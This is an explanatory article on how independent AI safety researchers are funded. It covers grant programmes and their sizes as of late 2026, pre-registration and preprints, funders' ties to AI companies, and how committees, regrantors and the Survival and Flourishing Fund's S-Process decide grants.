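# Independent AI safety research outside the large labs: grants, pre-registration and preprints

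## What independent AI safety research is and what it depends on

Independent AI safety research is work on the safety of artificial intelligence by people who do not work for an AI company, a university or an established research institute. Most live on grants. Since no institution vouches for them, they have to win readers' trust in other ways, commonly by publishing a study plan before seeing any results or by posting the finished paper where anyone can read it.

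AI safety research is work to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm, through misuse or by accident. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, divided the part about how developers build their systems into eleven approaches. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the numbers inside a trained model into concepts a person can follow. Others run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things before its developer releases it. The boundary between safety research and ordinary AI engineering is blurred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

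Some independent researchers work alone. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on humanity's long-run prospects, listed $30,000 in its report *August 2019* (2019) for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to do "independent AI Safety thinking" with tools from abstract mathematics. It also listed $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year building technical skills. Small teams count as independent too, if they have no legal entity of their own and no institute supporting them.

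Many people do independent research for a few months, between a training fellowship and a job or between two jobs. Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was in that position in October 2023. According to *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post by the small-grants platform Manifund, he received $7,200, which paid for five weeks of research. He would otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs.

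### What an employer supplies

An employer normally gives a researcher a salary, computing power, access to models, a legal entity to work under and an affiliation that reviewers recognise. Someone working alone has to find each of these separately.

Salary is the easiest to replace. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, offered individuals up to $300,000 a year for a full-time project. At most $150,000 of that could be pay, and the rest had to cover the project's expenses. A researcher with an expenses budget can rent computing power by the hour, which is enough for experiments on small models but nowhere near enough to build a leading one. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues put the cost of the computation for a leading model at tens of millions of dollars.

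Researchers can't get every kind of model access by paying for it. Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. But researchers can get a closed model's parameters, its training data or early access to an unreleased version only if the company agrees to share them. Long, for example, was wondering whether to ask for a desk, almost no engineering time and access to models. The $7,200 covered his time, but the model access still depended on someone agreeing to it.

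Legal standing is a problem for the funder as much as for the researcher, because a charity can pay another charity far more simply than it can pay an individual. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a fund manager counted grants to individuals among the legally complex ones. The usual workaround is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the grant on the researcher's behalf.

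A registered plan and a preprint do not fully replace a recognised name. The plan lets a reader check that the researcher chose the analysis before seeing the data, and the preprint gives specialists a complete paper to read, criticise and cite. Both make an unknown researcher's work easier to check, but neither comes with an expert's judgement that the work is good, so the researcher still needs someone to check it.

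### Money that takes no ownership share

Grants, prizes and stipends are non-dilutive funding, a term from start-up finance for money given without the funder taking a share of ownership in return. If a founder sells 20% of her company to a venture investor for $200,000 and a buyer later pays $10 million for the company, the investor gets $2 million. If she had received a $200,000 grant instead, she would still own the whole company and would keep the full $10 million.

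Independent researchers usually have no company to sell a stake in, so for them grants and venture investment differ mainly in what the funder hopes to get. A venture investor needs work that will earn money, while a grant-maker can pay for work that no customer would buy, such as a proof or an experiment that finds nothing.

Grants carry conditions. BERI required grantees to finish the project or explain what had gone wrong. It could ask for the money back if it saw neither a strong effort nor a useful lesson, though it told applicants it was unlikely to do so.

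In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and early funder, offered grants for work on AI alignment, by which he meant building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. When a grant ended, the researcher could ask him to put a dollar value on the results and then sell him up to half of the credit for them. In his example, Alice gets $60,000 for six months' work. Christiano values her output at $300,000, and she sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000, which funds another six months. The arrangement resembles an investor's stake, but instead of shares Alice sells moral credit, which is used to work out who did how much good.

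### A plan, a preprint and a Registered Report

A pre-registration is a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, which the researcher files before seeing the results. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the study plan and a journal provisionally accepts the paper before the results exist. A preprint is a complete paper, including results, which the researcher makes public before peer review or without it. People often confuse pre-registration with preprints, perhaps because researchers post both online as dated documents without waiting for a journal.

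Ana, an imagined researcher, wants to know whether a chatbot gives riskier medical advice when the user claims to be a doctor. She plans to ask three models the same 400 questions, each once with the claim and once without, and compare how often the models give advice that two doctors rate as dangerous. She predicts that the claim will raise that rate by at least five percentage points. The table shows how one year would go for her on each of two routes.

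| Month | Ana registers her own plan | Ana submits a Registered Report |
|---|---|---|
| January | She writes the plan. | She writes the same plan. |
| February | She files it with a public registry, which stamps the date. **This is the pre-registration.** Nobody has judged the plan. | She sends it to a journal. Reviewers criticise it and ask for more questions per model. |
| March | She runs the experiment and sees the results. | She revises the plan. |
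| May | She writes the paper and notes where she departed from the plan. | The journal provisionally accepts the paper, whatever the results turn out to be. |
| June | She posts the complete paper on a public server. **This is the preprint.** | She runs the experiment and sees the results. |
| September | She submits the paper to a conference, whose reviewers see the plan and the results together. | She sends the journal the full paper. Reviewers check that she followed the plan. |
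| December | The conference accepts or rejects it. | The journal publishes it. |

Ana could have posted the June preprint without registering anything in February, or registered the plan and never written a paper. She could still post a preprint of the full paper in September on the Registered Report route, while the journal finishes its checks.

If Ana puts her plan in a registry, readers can see whether the analysis in the paper is the one she promised, but the plan itself may be poor, and she may learn that only after the money is spent. Reviewers of a Registered Report can catch a bad design while she can still change it, but she has to wait several months, which is hard for someone living on a six-month grant.

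### A short history of small grants

Grants for AI safety existed before there was much of a system for paying individuals. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Elon Musk supplied most of the money. The foundation Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and described the call as open to small teams and individuals, although most of the announced winners worked at universities. Some of the money reached very small projects, such as AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI. It received $49,310 from the programme and $8,700 from an Oxford institute. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, calculated that this would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016,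 with a little left over for workshops and the website.

Christiano's 2017 offer was for individuals from the start. He planned to spend about $120,000 that year, at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months, and asked for applications of less than a page. The recipients he named were Peter Scheyer, who got $20,000, and Chris Pasek and Ryan Carey, who got $10,000 each. A non-profit would probably pay them as contractors. Christiano made the decisions alone and warned that he would favour areas he already understood.

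The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few other funders worked on AI safety. In February, *EA Funds beta launch* (Vaughan, 2017) announced a trial of a group of donor funds. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* planned for one manager, Nick Beckstead, to pick charities for the long-run future fund to support, so grants to individuals were not yet the fund's purpose. The fund was slow to make grants, and a critical forum post, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, counted only one by mid-December 2017.

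The fund's payout report *November 2018* (2018) lists four grantees sharing $95,500. The next, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 sharing $875,150, after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks. One of the 21, Connor Flexman, received $20,000 for independent research with a collaborator, according to the *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019). *November 2020* (2020) lists larger grants to individuals, including $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to develop a mathematical theory of alignment and up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo to do a PhD. EA Funds, the programme that ran the fund until it closed in 2026, put the total since 2017 at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. The average is roughly $42,000 a grant, including those to organisations.

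Other sources of funding opened alongside it. BERI set aside $750,000 for its 2018 round of grants to individuals. A year later it gave about $2 million, from donations by the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors and sends the money through charities. The fund can still recommend a grant for a lone researcher if a charity receives the money. In 2026, for example, it recommended $26,000 for research led by Petr Salaba, through the Czech association Epistea. Larger foundations also opened some calls to people with no employer. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, invited anyone in academia, in industry or working independently to apply for up to $1 million over two years.

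Manifund launched its regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million to give away in six months. Regrantors each receive a budget from a donor and make grants on their own judgement. The first 14 had between $50,000 and $400,000 each, and the platform looked for individuals and organisations that needed $1,000 to $200,000. Manifund borrowed the model from the FTX Future Fund, which had distributed about $100 million in six months before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed in 2022.

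### Why work outside the companies, and why not

The argument for independent research starts with what companies have reason to study. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability. Only two papers were about safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way. One was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers build to display deception or another fault in a simple form. None covered risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

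The three authors then asked whether reputation, regulation or the prospect of a more useful product would lead companies to work on the missing topics. They expected little change for safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety, and concluded that progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities. Their count is now more than two years old. It also omits work the companies kept private or published in some form other than a paper, so it is a better measure of the papers they published than of their research effort.

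Independent research is also useful because companies may not publish all their safety work. A company may withhold a result because competitors could use it to improve their own products, or because attackers could use it to get round a defence. Withholding results is sometimes justified, but it prevents other researchers from building on them. A company also has a conflict of interest when it tests a model it is about to sell.

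All of this supports work outside the companies, including work in university labs. The case for funding people with no institution is narrower. Christiano expected to fund topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or researchers with unusual backgrounds, whom a university department might never hire. EA Funds says that applicants who cannot get money soon enough may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Christiano was less sure that this is a loss, and wrote that many people should turn down funding like his and follow a more traditional career.

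The companies, however, hold the models, the data and the computing power. An outsider cannot examine a system that its developer has not released, or repeat a full-scale training run to see what caused a fault. Findings from a small model may not hold for a large one. Researchers inside a company can also put a working technique straight into a product, while an outsider has to persuade the company to adopt it. Despite their worries about gaps, Delaney and colleagues called the leading companies particularly well placed to do this research.

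How much this matters depends on the research question. Mathematical theory like Kosoy's needs hardly any computing power. Interpretability research does not require the largest models, which is why Delaney and colleagues thought it suited universities, and the same reasoning applies to one person with rented machines. But the companies were already publishing heavily on interpretability, so the topics that are cheapest to study from outside are not always neglected.

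Independent researchers often work with AI companies. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023, enough for six more months. He released SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying the internals of its open-weight Gemma models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Manifund chose his story for a fundraising appeal, so it is hardly typical.

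## Choosing a source of money

In late 2026, someone with no employer could apply to about ten programmes for money to do AI safety research. The funders with the largest budgets mostly choose their own grantees or pay only institutions, so an independent researcher has to find out which funders accept applications from individuals before comparing amounts and waiting times.

The table below lists funding sources as of 1 November 2026, based mainly on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is also one of the funders in the table. The details for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, come mostly from its *Grants*, *Rapid Grants* and *Career Transition Grants* pages, as they stood later that month. Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). It is a platform where several donors share applications and split the cost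 of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers Speculation Grants as a faster alternative to its main rounds.

| Programme | Who may apply | Grant size | Application | Stated decision time | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | People taking a next step in AI safety or biosecurity; BlueDot's own community has better odds | Up to $20,000 | About 15 minutes | About 5 days | Yes |
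| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | People ready to move full-time into either field | $20,000–$200,000 | About 45 minutes | About 2 weeks | Yes |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | People starting a project or organisation | $20,000–$200,000, for 6–12 months | About 45 minutes | About 4 weeks | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organisations, and existing ones with a new project | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Online form | 6–8 weeks, longer at present | Yes |
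| Manifund | Anyone willing to post a public proposal | Up to $500,000 | Public proposal | Days at best, with no guarantee | Yes |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Anyone willing to post a public proposal | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | Public proposal | About a week | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies in most countries | No set range | Four sections | At the end of each round | Yes, for a round closing in mid-December |
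| SFF Speculation Grants | Charities, companies, and individuals who already have a fiscal sponsor | No set range | Full SFF application | A week at best, often up to a month | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Individuals and early-stage organisations anywhere | No published range | 1–3 pages and a CV | First response within 21 days | Yes |
| ILIAD | Researchers and organisations working on foundational alignment | No published range | No stated length | No stated time | Yes |
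| Coefficient Giving, field-building calls | People and groups running training, events, media and similar projects | No set range | No stated length | Within 3 months | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Founders of new AI safety organisations | $200,000 to over $200 million | Expression of interest | No stated time | Yes |

A programme's upper limit can be a poor guide to what people receive. By late November, BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200, so the $20,000 limit is roughly six times the average grant. Going by BlueDot's published totals, the average Career Transition Grant was about $63,000 and the average Seed Grant about $79,000. Rapid Grants used to be smaller. BlueDot had given out a total of about $50,000 when it raised the limit to $10,000 and began paying for much more than computing power, according to *We’ve given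 out USD50,000 in rapid grants*.

BlueDot's five days is an average of past decisions, while most of the other times are targets that the funder may miss. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, aims for six to eight weeks but warns applicants on its form to expect longer. Manifund reports that the fund had not made any of its grants public by 1 November. Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations around 23 October and had published no results by the start of November, although at least one applicant had been told they would get money. The GTR fund opened only in September. Its 21 days is the time to either a decision or an invitation to a call, so the final decision may come later.

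Several of these programmes are a bad fit for someone who only wants to do research. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the largest AI safety funder, but its open calls are mostly for training programmes, events and other work that brings people into the field. Project Tailwind is for founders, and its grants start at $200,000. Coefficient's 2025 call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, suited individuals much better. It offered roughly $40 million over five months for anything from API credits (prepaid use of a commercial model) to the launch of a new research organisation. Manifund lists no successor to it among Coefficient's open calls.

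Coefficient Giving also used to fund individuals who wanted to change careers, and aimed to review their proposals within six weeks. In May 2026 it began assessing proposals jointly with BlueDot, and on 4 September it closed the programme and handed the work over to BlueDot. The main replacement is now BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, which generally don't cover a master's degree or a PhD.

Where a researcher lives can rule out a funder. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including India, China and Russia. Habryka accepts applications from anywhere but considers it close to impossible to pay people in India or Russia. SFF can recommend grants to charities in most countries, except those the US treats as foreign adversaries. It requires someone working alone to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. The GTR fund has no geographic focus, but an applicant in India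 should still ask whether the fund can pay them.

Besides these programmes, funders sometimes open short calls for applications. A Foresight Institute call that typically paid $30,000 to $100,000 closed on 31 October. Applications to the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, were due the same day.

### How much the funders give

The next table gives Manifund's figures for AI safety funding as of 1 November 2026. Many are estimates. When one funder pays another, the same money can appear in two rows, so adding up a column could count it twice.

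| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | A few calls, mostly for field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No open call |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
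| SFF | $35M | $64M | Speculation Grants, with a fiscal sponsor |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open application |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | No form; a proposal on Manifund may help |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No open AI safety call |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11M | Open applications |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10M | Open application |
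| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Public proposal |
| Transformative AI Fund (Long-Term Future Fund in 2025) | $1.2M | $4M | Open application |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. Coefficient's $1 billion is its planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. The GTR figure is a rough yearly share of the €50 million that GTR's founder, German technology investor Jan Beckers, promised over three to seven years.

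Forecasts also went wrong within the year. SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but the main round alone ended with $63.13 million in recommendations, according to Manifund. The four programmes in BlueDot's overview, including one for journalists and other media creators, totalled about $11.9 million by late November. That was already more than Manifund expected for the year, partly because its estimate left out Seed Grants.

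BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund take applications all year from individuals with no sponsor. Together they expect to give about $33 million in 2026, much of it to organisations. That total is roughly 3% of what Coefficient plans to spend. Lightcone Commons would more than double the amount open to individuals if its rounds run on time.

### Money that individuals mostly cannot reach

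Some funding calls are open only to institutions. AI Forge, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university-led work on interpretability, control and related topics. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year. Only US universities may apply, and abstracts for the current cycle were due on 6 November 2026. An independent researcher's best chance is to find a professor who is applying and wants a collaborator.

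Mercor, a company with a platform of paid experts, announced a $5 million safety fund in September. It covers researchers' hours, API costs and conference stipends. Applicants must be in the US or the UK, and Manifund reports that the money goes to the researcher's institution, which can be a university, a non-profit, a public benefit corporation or a small start-up that does not sell AI training data. An independent researcher with no institution would therefore not qualify, though one who has already set up a suitable company might.

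The eligibility rules are less clear for the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Manifund names the fund's backers but does not say who may apply. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) required applicants to be based in the UK and have a host organisation that could receive the money, but the Alignment Project is a separate scheme and may have different rules. A researcher without a host should ask the institute before writing a proposal.

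Other funders find their grantees themselves. Astralis, the OpenAI Foundation and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund have no open application for AI safety research, and Longview and Schmidt Sciences had no open call for it on 1 November. Macroscopic takes proposals by email but doesn't answer most of them. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start new organisations, offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 and can be contacted only by email.

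Posting a public proposal is one way to get the attention of a funder that has no application form. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 28 grants totaling $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026, and Manifund suggests that anyone who wants money from the fund post a proposal on Manifund's site. This makes the researcher's plan and budget public, which may be awkward for someone who has not yet told their employer they are leaving.

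### Finding $15,000 within a month

Ana, the imagined researcher studying chatbots' medical advice, needs two doctors to each rate 2,400 answers from three models. At a minute per answer, each doctor works 40 hours, so the two cost $4,800 at $60 an hour. She also budgets $600 for the models and $9,600 for three months' living costs, for a total of $15,000.

She should apply for a Rapid Grant first. It can pay for living costs as well as tools, the form takes about 15 minutes, and decisions typically come within a week. She would then submit a claim, and BlueDot would pay her a lump sum after finishing its checks. The acceptance email sets out when the money will arrive, so she should not promise the doctors a start date until she has that email. Bank transfer and currency charges may come out of her $15,000.

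Ana's request is almost five times the average Rapid Grant, so she could offer a smaller version, such as one model and 800 answers, which would cut the doctors' fees to $1,600. BlueDot wants to reduce catastrophic risks, and risky medical advice is not obviously one of them, so she would need to explain the connection. She could perhaps argue that a model that is less cautious with users who claim to be doctors may also be less cautious with users who claim to be virologists. If that is not why she is doing the study, a medical research funder would be a better choice.

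She can post the same plan on Manifund that day. Regrantors there sometimes decide within days, although they don't have to reply. The Falcon Fund also works quickly, but most of its grants are $25,000 or more.

The other programmes are unlikely to pay Ana in time. An SFF Speculation Grant could be approved after a week, but SFF says charitable grants usually take about 20 more business days to pay out, so she would wait about five weeks even if she already has a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Commons lets some people make grants immediately from a budget a donor has given them. In the original version of the launch post, Habryka hoped that in future rounds most successful applicants would get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. He warned that these direct grants would be limited in the first round, so Ana could apply but should not count on one.

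### Finding $120,000 for a year

Tomas, also a hypothetical example, is a software engineer who has spent his evenings reproducing interpretability papers. He wants to leave his job and do his own research for a year. He needs $84,000 for salary and tax, $24,000 for rented computing power and $12,000 for travel and unexpected costs.

A BlueDot Career Transition Grant is the closest match. BlueDot lists establishing "a sustained independent contribution" as one use of the grant, so Tomas does not have to promise to look for a job afterwards. He would prepare links to his best work, a list of milestones, a simple budget and an explanation of how the research could reduce catastrophic risk. His reproduced papers would help, because BlueDot looks for recent action as well as an intention to enter the field. BlueDot also interviews selected applicants.

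He could not keep even a part-time job during the grant. He would send BlueDot brief weekly updates, attend regular check-ins and write a report at the end. If he accepted a full-time job after seven months, he would have to return the unspent money. His $120,000 request is nearly twice the average Career Transition Grant, so he should also work out what he could finish in six months for $60,000.

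The programme suits Tomas because he is changing careers. Someone who has lived on grants for three years would find it harder to describe another year as a transition. They would do better to start with the Transformative AI Fund or GTR.

The Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, so the $120,000 Tomas needs for his year is within its range. But the fund started with only about $0.9 million, of which his grant would use around an eighth, and it is still raising more. The $120,000 also fits the Falcon Fund's range. That fund renewed its call for proposals in September with $500,000 to give, having made five grants totaling $140,000, an average of $28,000. GTR doesn't publish grant sizes, but it funds individuals, and a proposal of at most three pages would take him little time.

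Tomas could also apply to Lightcone Commons. The cutoff for its second round is three weeks before the round closes in mid-December. Habryka estimates that applicants will have the money within a month of the recommendations, or later if they live outside the US. The platform has imported recent applications from Manifund, so one well-written proposal could reach several funders. If one of them offers only half the budget, Tomas can ask another for the remaining $60,000, provided he tells both.

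Schmidt Sciences plans to take up to three fellows in residence for 2027 at $160,000 each. Its priorities include alignment and interpretability, and it gives priority to applications that arrive by 15 December 2026. The fellowship would pay Tomas more than his own plan, but he would no longer be working independently.

### How close a funder is to AI companies

Researchers who study AI companies' products also have reason to care where their money comes from. A company can influence research without telling anyone what to write, by paying for some topics and not others, helping choose who works on them, having a say in when results come out, or refusing access to a model. A researcher can check any grant by asking who supplies the money, selects the work, can block publication and controls access to the models.

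Astralis has the strictest published policy on whose money it accepts. Well over a dozen donors pay into its pool, and it takes no money from governments, major AI companies or their employees. Manifund names the Institute for Law & AI's EU team and the Singapore AI Safety Hub among its grantees, but individuals cannot apply.

Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Besides making grants, Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity. On 22 October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. For example, if Coefficient puts $5 million into a company that tests AI systems, and a new law it supported requires such tests and raises the value of its shares to $50 million, the $45 million gain goes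 to the charity instead of Coefficient.

The gifts could be large. According to Manifund, the Against Malaria Foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth. The policy removes a financial interest, but a funder may still want the companies it backed to succeed. The policy also applies only "by default", which allows for exceptions.

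The OpenAI Foundation is much closer to a company. It is a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its programme on AI resilience, which includes model safety. If a grantee found a serious fault in an OpenAI model and customers left because of it, the foundation's assets could lose value. The foundation may still fund such research, but outsiders cannot yet check. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

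Pooled funds make it harder to tell how much of the money comes from AI companies. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. A government institute runs the fund, which puts some distance between the companies and the grantees. But nobody has published how much each backer gave, so an applicant cannot tell whether the companies supplied a tenth of the £27 million or most of it.

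The AI Safety Fund was another mixture of company and philanthropic money, with over $10 million in all. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, and the forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Because the companies' own association is now in charge, a researcher would have more reason to ask who judges the proposals. This matters little to individuals now, because all 11 grantees in the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are organisations or universities, and the forum is keeping the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

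Companies also donate computing power. On 13 October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power with a stated value of $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A donation like this can make a large experiment possible, but the researcher cannot use it to pay rent. It may also draw people towards research that needs a lot of computing power and away from mathematical theory.

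A grant agreement should state who can block publication, and a researcher should check it for any right to approve, edit or delay the paper before signing. A fixed delay of a few weeks can be reasonable if it gives a company time to repair a security flaw, but a right to withhold consent indefinitely would let the funder suppress an unwelcome result. BlueDot's public conditions for Rapid Grants require written approval for material changes to the plan and a completion report within 60 days of finishing. They don't give BlueDot a right to approve papers, but a researcher should still read the agreement itself. In its recent call, the Foresight Institute required grantees to make all their work open-source.

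Ana could pass the first three checks and still depend on the companies whose chatbots she is testing. If she pays for access as an ordinary customer, she does not need their approval to begin, but a company could close her account or replace the model halfway through the study. Free credits would save her money, and early access might let her test a model before its release, but either would give the company more control. She could make one of the three an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back once she has downloaded it.

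## How applications are judged

Two funders can reach different answers on the same proposal because they make decisions differently. If five people have to agree to fund a year of interpretability research, one enthusiastic supporter may not be enough, whereas an applicant to a funder where one person controls the budget has to convince only that person.

### Committees with open applications

For several years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for an individual to apply at any time for a grant for almost any work on long-run risks. In mid-2020, it had five part-time managers and ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. The managers scored the applications, and the fund used the average score to count the good ones in each round.

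Averaging the committee's scores favours proposals that most members consider sound. It works against a strange proposal that two managers love and three don't understand, unless the two can persuade the others in discussion.

That discussion became rarer once the fund began accepting applications all year and received more of them. By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications, and the chair then reviewed them. The managers shared a budget but worked more as individuals than as a committee, so an applicant's chances depended partly on which manager evaluated the application.

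Managers wrote out an explicit estimate of costs and benefits for perhaps 5–20% of grants. More often they made comparisons. One manager compared a new request with a grant that was only just worth making, and asked how many such grants the same money would fund. If the borderline grant is $30,000, a $90,000 proposal has to look better than three of them. An applicant can therefore improve a proposal by making it cheaper.

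The standard also depends on how much money the fund has. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer, and under the new bar it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The fund's *April 2023* (2023) reports that the managers then put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the new bar. Some applicants didn't know about the hold, including one who had emailed twice in four months without getting an answer.

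### One person with a budget

A regrantor chooses projects without asking a committee, so the main check on their judgement comes after the grant. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million through Manifund, which handles the payments and legal work. For 2026, Manifund proposed starting budgets of about $100,000 each, with more money for regrantors whose early grants looked promising.

A regrantor can act on information that would never appear on an application form. Rob Long, who researches AI consciousness, wasn't sure he should ask anyone for support, so a committee waiting for applications might never have heard from him. Joel Becker, the regrantor who funded him for five weeks, already knew that Long was an expert with good contacts at AI companies and experiments ready to run.

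The weakness of regranting is that regrantors can only fund projects they hear about. Someone in Lagos with no contacts in the field may have a better idea than Long's but no chance to mention it to a regrantor over lunch. Public proposals help a little, because regrantors can find strangers' projects there, but nobody has to read them. A regrantor also has no colleague to point out that they are about to fund a friend's bad idea.

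One person can also judge an open call. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Max Harms, the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, describes himself as an experienced alignment researcher who had never made grants before. He read more than 100 applications for the first round. The open call allowed people he didn't know to apply, and a specialist read every proposal, but if Harms had a blind spot, it affected every decision.

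### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes its main recommendations with the S-Process, which produces a single list of grant amounts even when its several evaluators disagree. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. The "S" stands for simulation, because an app shows evaluators and funders where the money would go under different choices.

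The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gives the fullest description, in its announcement for the second half of 2023. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The funders agree on a group of recommenders, who will evaluate the applications. There were six in that round.
2. Each recommender gives the app a marginal value function for each application they evaluate. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the project already has. The first $20,000 might pay for the central experiment and the last $20,000 for a conference trip.
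3. The app takes the recommenders in turn. At each turn it assigns some money to the project that this recommender's curves put first.
4. The recommenders meet to discuss their evaluations. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person votes for as many topics as they like. They then revise their curves and the app recalculates the amounts, until the end of the last meeting.
5. The funders enter similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much they value letting each one direct more money.
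6. The funders make final adjustments and decide what to pay. They can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

An invented example shows why the turns matter. Beth and Carl are recommenders who each have $40,000 to direct, in steps of $20,000. They are considering two applications for $60,000 each, one to fund Tomas for six months and one for a training course. The table shows how highly each recommender values the next $20,000 for each project.

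| Next $20,000 | Beth | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas, first | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Tomas, second | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Tomas, third | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Course, first | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Course, second | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Course, third | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Beth goes first and gives Tomas $20,000, because 9 is her highest number. Carl gives $20,000 to the course. On their second turns, Beth gives Tomas another $20,000, which she rated 8, and Carl gives the course another $20,000, which he rated 6, so each project ends up with $40,000. If they had averaged their numbers and worked down the list, the course would have received $60,000 and Tomas, whom Carl thinks little of, only $20,000.

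The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom). SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants, of which 33 had money from only one track and nine from all three. Each track had at least three recommenders, so a grant from a single track may still have had several supporters.

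In its 2025 round, SFF also added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. It directed $3.58 million of that round's $34.33 million. In the 2026 main round it directed $10.40 million of $63.13 million, according to Manifund.

The app adds together the amounts that the tracks recommend, so a track that recommends nothing doesn't cancel another track's support. In 2025 the Main Track recommended $80,000 for research led by David Lorell, the Freedom Track $110,000, the synthetic recommender $40,000 and the Fairness Track nothing, for a total of $230,000.

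An applicant usually has to convince one person before SFF evaluates the application. SFF guarantees a place in the round only to applicants who have already received a Speculation Grant, its faster form of funding. About 40 people can approve these grants, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. According to someone familiar with the process who commented in the discussion of *Lightcone Commons*, recommenders can bring in an application without one, but few applicants can count on this.

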